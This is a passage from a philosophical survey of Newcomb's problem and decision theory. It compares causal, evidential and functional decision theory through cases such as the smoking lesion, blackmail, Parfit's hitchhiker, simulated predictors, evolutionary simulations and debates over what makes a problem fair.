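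Viger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the existence of a common cause. They argue that a rational person's psychology shapes both the forecast and her choice, and they compare a decision to a golf swing. A golfer who plans to stop swinging as soon as she has hit the ball will hit it badly, although the follow-through comes after the ball has left. The comparison fits someone who already had a plan when Cassandra interviewed her, but not someone who first considers the question afterwards. It also does not explain why a common cause should count in favour of one-boxing but not against smoking.

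Neal's predictor is also awkward for FDT. It goes by library records, as MacAskill's goes by nationality, and neither models the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent presumably takes both boxes. At 70% accuracy, she expects to get $301,000, the same as a CDT agent. FDT therefore loses its advantage over CDT with the kind of predictor most likely to exist.

### A predictor that simulates the chooser

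Neal doubts that statistics about groups could make a predictor 99.99% accurate. Some people's choices depend on whether they happen to remember something, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that to foresee such choices, the predictor would have to scan the chooser's brain and simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room around her. This is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. No one knows whether a good enough approximation is possible.

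Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious and has thoughts like the real person's, so someone facing the boxes cannot tell which of the two she is. If she is real, taking only one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If each is equally likely, CDT favours one box by

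0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT recommends one box here because the agent's choice may be what causes the forecast. EDT recommends it too.

The argument does not need functionalism to be true, or even likely. Let *s* be the agent's probability that she is the simulation. CDT recommends one box whenever

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

or when *s* is above about 0.001. Suppose she gives functionalism only a 1% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is true she is equally likely to be either one. Then *s* is 0.005, five times what is required. She should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that a simulation could not have experiences like hers. Neal thinks that someone who is certain of this should treat the simulation like any other statistical forecast.

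The argument also requires the simulation to care about the real person. The simulation will probably cease to exist soon after choosing, so if it cares only about itself, it has nothing to gain. A selfish agent would therefore decide as if she were real, and under CDT she would take both boxes. Neal finds such selfishness bizarre in a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. But if the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, the simulation only has to value each dollar the real person receives at more than a tenth of a cent.

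Some will object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the agent may be choosing before the predictor fills the boxes. Neal replies that, if so, Newcomb's problem is impossible with a nearly perfect predictor. He concludes that in either case, the strong appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is this accurate is no argument against CDT.

Neal's claim that only a simulation could be so accurate is less secure. A predictor who invited only philosophers who have defended one answer in print for decades would probably be right about nearly all of them. Neal can answer that these philosophers know their own records, so each could infer the forecast before choosing. A better objection is that a predictor might use hidden facts about the brain without reproducing a whole mind. Published versions of the problem often set the accuracy between 90% and 99%, and Neal does not show that a predictor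 this accurate would need a conscious simulation. He admits that it is hard to say whether there is any middle ground without a better understanding of consciousness.

If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, a person can do better by choosing at random. Suppose the predictor follows the majority of three simulations, and each takes one box with the same probability as the real person. The best probability of taking one box is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal uses this gain to argue against treating the person and her simulations as a single agent who must always make the same choice. He notes that an artificial intelligence on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he considers that a different problem from the one about human beings.

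Neal also asks whether the seller who profits from CDT agents could exist. He argues that a CDT agent facing a related problem of Ahmed's would keep changing her mind until time ran out, and that only a detailed simulation could predict where she would stop. If the same is true of the box buyer, the seller could not predict his choice by ordinary means. With a $3 prize, she must be right more than two-thirds of the time to make a profit. But with a prize just above $2, she only needs to do slightly better than chance, and she might manage that by using ordinary patterns in people's choices.

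### Elections, careers and marriages

Newcomb's problem may also arise in situations without boxes. Jack Spencer's review, also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, suggests monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas as examples. According to the blog post on Ahmed's work, Ahmed accepts only prisoner's dilemmas as realistic examples. A player may take her own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Neal calculates that, with Newcomb's prizes, EDT recommends cooperating unless the player already knows as much as she would from seeing about 1,000 such choices, split evenly between cooperating and defecting. He compares these cases to his impersonal version because nobody forecasts what the individual player will do.

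He gives a similar analysis of voting, and describes a case where EDT gives an odd result. A voter who supports the liberal candidate is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Her decision to vote would be evidence that other conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the conservative. So EDT gives her a reason to stay at home even if voting is no trouble for her.

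Greene thinks that open Newcomb problems are everywhere but allows that closed ones may be very rare, so he can agree with much of what Bermúdez says. EDT and CDT give the same advice in open problems, so everyday examples would test both theories against rules such as FDT, but not against each other.

Besides parole, marriage and security clearances, Greene mentions tenure, a permanent university post. A university wants to give tenure to people who will keep working hard, but a professor who has it may prefer to relax. Greene says the university only has to predict slightly better than chance. As with Hume's farmers, whether this is enough depends on the stakes. If relaxing is worth a thousandth as much as the post, a disposition to keep working is worth having if it makes tenure about 0.1% more likely. If relaxing is worth half as much as the post, the disposition has to more than double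 the chance of tenure. Greene notes that even with Newcomb's prizes, the required accuracy rises to about two-thirds if extra money matters less to people the more they have.

Most of these examples also violate Greene's assumptions about the hitchhiker, who faces no serious penalty for refusing to pay. A parolee who breaks the rules may return to prison, and an official who leaks secrets may be prosecuted. Spouses deal with each other every day and can leave. Professors have reputations to protect, and many enjoy their research. When such consequences outweigh the temptation, CDT also recommends keeping the commitment, and a parole board or a fiancée is only predicting that someone will act in his own interests.

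Reputation and penalties cannot explain why someone resists a temptation that nobody would find out about, such as a secret affair. Love or conscience often explain it, but then betrayal is not the better act by that person's own standards. A true open Newcomb problem requires a betrayal that would benefit the person overall, and another person who could have foreseen it and withheld trust. Such moments must occur in some marriages and careers, but Greene's examples do not show that they are common.

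Greene's runner, who cannot get herself out of the door unless she believes she will stop after three laps, seems a better example because nobody else is involved. He accepts that keeping a burdensome promise can influence other people's later forecasts, but not the runner's own, because she would know her motive. But stopping can still be evidence of what she will do later, even if she knows why she stopped. If she stops after three laps today so that she can rely on such promises tomorrow, she will have the same motive tomorrow and can expect to stop then too. Running a fourth lap may therefore prevent many future runs, which gives her a reason to stop even under CDT, except on the last run of her life.

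## Whether the agents who do best choose rationally

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Hitchhikers who would pay usually get home, while those who would refuse usually die in the desert. Many people conclude that one-boxers and payers must be choosing better. David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, summed up their challenge in 1981 as "Why ain'cha rich?", and philosophers still call the argument that.

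### Why two-boxers are not rich

Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants only money and knows the rules. Anybody could have foreseen that one-boxers would usually win more than two-boxers, so the difference is not a matter of luck. If choosing rationally means choosing in a way that tends to get people what they want, one-boxers seem to be the rational ones.

Greene quotes Lewis's reply: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both. About 990 of the one-boxers have a full box, compared with about 10 of the two-boxers. Among people with a full box, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with an empty box. On Lewis's view, one-boxers win more on average because they had better opportunities, not because they made better use of them.

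Gibbard and Harper explained why one-boxers get the better opportunities: if someone who predicts behaviour well pays richly for irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. Gibbard and Harper also pointed out that when both boxes are open, EDT agents take both and end up as poor as CDT agents. An evidential theorist who appeals to the one-boxers' riches therefore has to explain why the same appeal does not count against EDT.

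Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor can make a foolish rule profitable. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could enrich only the people who follow it, but we would still reject the rule because it gives bad advice almost everywhere else. To dismiss the one-boxers' winnings in the same way, we would need separate evidence that one-boxing is foolish. In their view, the smoking lesion provides such evidence against EDT, but not against FDT, whose followers smoke. They conclude that explaining away FDT agents' success by calling them irrational assumes the point in dispute. This is a good answer to Gibbard and Harper, but not to Lewis's point about opportunities, which holds whether or not one-boxers are irrational.

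Greene answers, as in the desert case, that the predictor responds to what people will do, not to how they decide. Suppose guilt would make it rational for a hitchhiker to pay, but she is weak-willed and would keep the money anyway. The driver predicts this and leaves her in the desert, so in this version he punishes irrationality.

So the predictor does not penalize agents simply for following CDT. But this does not show that paying is rational for someone who would feel no guilt, and Greene allows that a causal theorist might have an independent argument that it is not. Lewis could also restate his claim to say that the driver rewards paying, which is irrational for a person who is already safe and cares only about money and survival.

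### Binding and charm

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne blamed the CDT agent's losses on her inability to bind herself, not on irrationality. In one of their cases, which has no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve eat as many as she likes, but she must leave Eden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other slices, eating one more gives her a little extra pleasure and cannot turn a finite number of slices into an infinite one. So she eats them all and loses Eden. If she could bind herself to stop after a million slices, she would get to stay in Eden. Their explanation is plausible here because it is hard to name a slice she should have refused.

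Greene uses the comparison with charm to argue that this explanation does not apply to predictors. Even if people with some ability avoid a loss, it does not follow that everyone else suffers the loss because they lack that ability.

Binding is admittedly more relevant than charm, because it changes what the hitchhiker will do, which is what the driver is trying to predict. But a better test is to compare a CDT agent and an FDT agent who meet the same driver, neither of whom can bind herself. He will probably rescue only the FDT agent, and the inability they share cannot explain the difference. Binding would help the CDT agent, but she needs that help only because of what she would otherwise choose in town.

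### The act, the disposition and the policy

Another blackmail case, from Yudkowsky and Soares, shows how much depends on what we assess. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program notifies the agent when it starts.

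If we assess the act, the blackmail victim should pay, since she will lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents both pay. Before the blackmail, they would also have paid to bind themselves to refuse, because the blackmailer would then probably have left them alone.

If we assess dispositions, a tendency to refuse looks better for the same reason. But that tendency may be hard to acquire, or it may lead her to refuse when refusing does no good.

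A policy is only a plan, so we can assess it without asking how anyone would come to have it. Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer mistakenly starts the program against someone who would refuse, and suppose that she never overlooks anyone who would pay. The expected losses are:

Policy of paying: $1,000

Policy of refusing: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy if *e* is below 0.001. At 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even after she gets the notice and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. At 0.002, refusing costs $2,000 on average, so she pays. Someone with a fixed habit of ignoring threats would refuse in both cases.

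| What we assess | What counts | Result when *e* is 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Its results once the notice has arrived | Pay |
| The disposition | Everything that follows from being such a person | Become someone who refuses, if the change is cheap |
| The policy | Its average result before any notice arrives | Refuse |

A causal theorist can accept all three rows. MacAskill, for example, has proposed assessing acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its own effects. The theories conflict only if we judge whether an act is rational by assessing the disposition or policy behind it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes arguments of this kind, which infer that an act is rational because a beneficial way of deliberating directs it. Parfit's coconut case is a counterexample to a similar inference from useful beliefs, and critics of FDT use the Bomb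 case against the inference from beneficial policies to rational acts.

### Planning from the beginning

Greene accepts the inference from plans to acts but thinks that earlier philosophers assessed plans from the wrong time. Gauthier did not specify a time. McClennen's resolute chooser assesses a plan from the time she adopted it, but someone who first hears of the prediction when she is offered the boxes has no plan to keep, so she takes both. Andreou calls open problems of this kind, where the agent has no warning, "Newxin puzzles".

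Christopher Meacham described a theory in 2010 that does not require an actual plan. On his "cohesive decision theory", the agent follows the complete strategy that she would choose using her initial beliefs. We might take these to be the beliefs she would have with no evidence at all. Greene objects that she would then not know what day it was. Suppose that the driver makes his prediction on 1 July 2013. Before that date, a plan to pay helps her get rescued, but afterwards it only costs her $1,000. If the driver is almost never wrong, the plan is worthwhile only if the probability that it is still before 1 July exceeds

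$1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the driver wanted $500,000, the probability would have to exceed one half. So whether she should pay could depend on how early in history he made his prediction, even though that seems irrelevant.

This objection assumes that a strategy matters only through its causal effects, which Meacham left open. The problem disappears if we treat the strategy as evidence instead, because being a payer is good evidence of rescue whatever the date. But the evidential version could also advise people with a harmless taste for smoking to abstain, because a strategy of abstaining would be evidence that they had no lesion.

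Greene's own theory, *inceptive maximisation*, judges plans from the beginning but uses everything the agent has learned since. She should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning, even if she never made that plan. If she discovers in town that the driver was only guessing, planning to pay would have brought no advantage, so she should keep her money.

Greene uses a case with two predictions to show that it isn't enough to follow a plan that was best at some earlier time. A psychologist gives the agent $1,000,000 if he predicts that she will turn down $1,000. Before he makes his prediction, a second psychologist gives her $1,000,000,000 if he predicts that she will accept the $1,000. Each is 90% accurate. People who would accept average about $900 million, and people who would refuse average about $101 million, so the best plan before both predictions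 is to accept. Between the two predictions, however, the best plan is to refuse. A rule of following any plan that was once best would therefore tell the agent both to accept and to refuse. Greene avoids the contradiction by assessing plans from before both predictions, so the agent accepts.

He prefers to take "the beginning" to mean the beginning of everything. If it meant the start of the agent's life, a prediction made just before her birth would call for a different choice from one made just after it. An inceptive maximiser takes one box whether the boxes are open or closed. She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because chance produces the lesion and no plan could have prevented it.

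The theory gives one rule for all these cases, but its basis is odd. Nobody could have made a plan at the beginning of the universe, so the agent has to imagine one that was in force before anyone existed to hold it. She needs much the same map from decisions to predictions as an FDT agent does to work out which predictions would have matched the plan. She also burns to death in Bomb, because leaving $100 behind is worse on average than a tiny risk of meeting a bomb.

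### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim that FDT agents do best to what they call *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They restrict it because a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say they have been unable to find an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

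Bentham's Bulldog thinks this restriction is arbitrary. He imagines a predictor who fills a box with cash only for people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and says Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. But his predictor pays people for how they would behave in a different problem, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for how they will behave in the problem they actually face.

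A fair problem is hard to define precisely. Suppose an experimenter has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The experimenter responds only to acts, yet the FDT agent always loses. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison is with a CDT agent who is punished for doing what a copy of *herself* does. They admit they do not know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

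The definition of fairness also has to let winnings depend on what an agent would have done in situations that never arise. In the open Newcomb problem, an agent may find an empty box because of what she would have done if it had been full. If fairness required winnings to depend only on acts people actually perform, this problem would be unfair to her, and the desert case would be unfair to a hitchhiker who never reaches a cash machine. A causal theorist could reasonably insist on this narrower definition, and FDT's best results would then no longer count.

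### A father who followed FDT

Schwarz describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no child, his father might well have had none, and the man would not exist. He would much rather live miserably than not exist, so FDT tells him to have a child. A CDT agent with the same father has no child and is happier.

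Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life 40, and never existing 0, and that both men always follow their theories.

| The man would follow | His father followed | Value to the man |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | FDT | 40 |
| CDT | FDT | 100 |
| FDT | CDT | 0 (never born) |
| CDT | CDT | 0 (never born) |

Schwarz compares the top two rows. The CDT agent does better because his father did not reason as he does. A defender of FDT can say that this comparison resembles the experimenter with the copy, since everyone in it has a father who follows FDT. If each man's father shared his theory, the FDT agent would have a miserable life and the CDT agent would never have been born.

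But even if the problem is unfair, the FDT agent still has to choose, and he knows that he exists and that his father made the decision long ago. The hitchhiker who pays in town can at least say that the driver rescued her because of what *she* would do. The FDT agent accepts a miserable life because of what his father would have done if the theory they share had recommended something else, which makes it harder to defend the sacrifice as part of his own good policy.

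Schwarz also argues that "doing better" depends on whom we compare. Among people who have already received a blackmailer's demand, CDT agents do better because they pay a small sum and escape ruin. Over whole lives, FDT agents may do better because they receive fewer demands. An engineer designing an agent to succeed would care about whole lives, but Schwarz does not think this determines what a person should do after receiving a demand.

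The engineer would not have to choose FDT either. Schwarz imagines a woman called Twinky and her clone in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, she wants to minimize the total. Her silence reduces it from ten years to two if the clone is also silent, and makes no difference if the clone confesses. CDT therefore permits her to stay silent. Similarly, a proud person might prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail. Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it would almost never meet a predictor who offered them.

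Evolution could have made people cooperate and resist threats by changing what they want, which weakens the argument that it must have favoured FDT. This possibility does not settle which decision rule best serves the wants agents already have.

### A simulated population

Greene predicts that, given enough time and variety, people will adopt rules that bring success, because the other rules keep producing painful results. Noah Topper tested a similar idea with computer simulations in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. He left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity.

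In his main simulation, 10,000 agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 7 and mutual defection 4. If only one player defected, she earned 10 and the other earned 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected (as CDT agents would), and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent.

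After 100 games, the program copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also reassigned 0.1% of the agents to a random type. In the first generation, the average payoffs were 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and FDT agents later took over the population. When the signal was only 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy.

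FDT also won when CDT agents started with most of the population, but it seems to have reached half the population through the random reassignments rather than through better decisions. FDT agents did not start cooperating with one another until the two groups were about equal in size. The reassignments push the shares towards equality whether or not either type is doing well, and without them the shares stayed at about nine to one. Gauthier's constrained maximisers face the same difficulty when there are too few of them.

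The simulation also does not separate the effect of FDT's reasoning from the effect of its signal. An agent that showed the FDT signal and simply cooperated with anyone else who showed it would have earned the same 6.8 in the first generation, without reasoning about decision functions.

Topper then simulated the open Newcomb problem with 3,000 agents, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a 99% accurate predictor. An FDT agent averages 9,910 a round and a CDT agent 1,100, so FDT quickly took over, even when every agent began with CDT. When he chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. The program paid agents according to the predictor's forecasts and let the highest earners multiply, so these results illustrate the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument without adding to it, and Lewis had already agreed that one-boxers get rich.

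Topper's last simulation is a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess, with numbers from 0 to 100. Some agents guessed at random, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. In the first round, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. But Topper had programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another's guesses, and he concedes that this made them rather shallow. An agent can follow CDT and still expect similar agents to guess as she does. If both groups had expected this of every non-random guesser, they would all have guessed 20, and neither group would have had an advantage.

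### Imposing one theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes a measure from the point of view of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education. The score of a theory *d* is

E(U(d))

the average utility people would have if everyone followed *d*.

The smoking lesion shows why it matters that the policy-maker intervenes. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that at present only those people smoke. Refrainers now average $990,000 and smokers $11,000, so smokers seem to choose badly, but the gap is due to the lesion. If the policy-maker made everyone refrain, the average would be $500,000, and if she made everyone smoke, it would be $501,000. Her intervention wouldn't change who has the lesion, so the averages would differ only by the $1,000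 pleasure of smoking.

Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT under two conditions: people have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses, and the theory affects their welfare only through their acts. He also proves that a new theory, *personal decision theory*, scores at least as well as any other under these conditions. According to this theory, each person should do what would be best for her in particular, not what would be best on average. If smoking were good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, everyone should smoke according to CDT, but only that 60% should according to personal decision theory. The second result is not very surprising, because correct beliefs here include knowing exactly how each act would turn out for oneself, and anyone who knows that should use it.

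In Newcomb's problem the second condition fails, because the theory that people follow may change what the predictor forecasts. Let *c* be the chance that she forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and *d* the chance if everyone follows EDT. The scores are:

CDT: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000

EDT: (1 − d) × $1,000,000

CDT scores higher than EDT only if c − d is less than 0.001. If the predictor is 99% accurate and notices the change of theory, c − d is 0.98 and EDT scores $979,000 more. If she relies on old library records, as Neal's predictor might, imposing a theory today changes none of her forecasts, and CDT scores $1,000 more. Sjölander did not study FDT, but under his assumptions any theory that makes everyone take one box scores the same as EDT.

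This measure is clear, and it avoids comparing people who were already different. But a policy-maker who imposes a theory before the predictor arrives is acting like a CDT agent who binds herself in advance. Causal theorists can agree that the policy-maker should teach everyone to take one box, and still think that a student who reaches the boxes should take both.

### Different answers or different questions

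In 2026, several writers argued about whether FDT and CDT answer the same question. Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theory is about which choices are sensible when someone makes them. He considers which dispositions are useful and how to program an AI to be interesting but separate questions. He adds that every theory does best by its own measure. CDT agents choose the act that causes the most utility, and EDT agents choose the act that would lead them to expect the most utility, so showing that FDT does best by its own measure cannot settle the dispute.

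*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is more even-handed. It says that FDT's critics judge what happens in one branch of events, while its defenders judge the whole policy. The essay compares FDT's strangest advice to behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Someone offered $1 out of $10 loses a dollar by refusing, but if proposers can foresee that she would refuse, they will offer her more. The essay concludes that the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle which way of judging her is right.

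In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied gives the two sides different subjects. Decision theory would study which acts are rational, and commitment theory would study which acts to commit to. Schmied suggests committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, instead of binding oneself against one blackmailer at a time. A person who keeps this "great commitment" acts as FDT recommends.

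Like a contract to take one box, this commitment comes too late to influence a predictor who has already examined the agent. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet predicted us in enough detail. That is a reasonable practical answer, but it means the advice matches FDT's only because there have been no such predictors so far.

A commenter, Wei, objected to giving up the word "rational". He wanted an account on which people should always do what is rational, without having to force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. Another commenter, Kenny, compared the dispute to the one between act and rule utilitarians, because the best procedure to adopt need not recommend the best act every time. Schmied answered that FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the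 act that looks irrational in the situation is actually correct. He agrees with them, and in *Decision theory and metaphysics* he says that their view requires metaphysical commitments, which he thinks are true.

Schmied is right that Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a rival theory of rational choice, not just as advice for engineers or for people who can still commit themselves. Treating rational decisions and good commitments as separate subjects also leaves open whether the hitchhiker at the cash machine should pay, even if she learns that keeping her money is the rational decision and that paying is the right commitment to honour.
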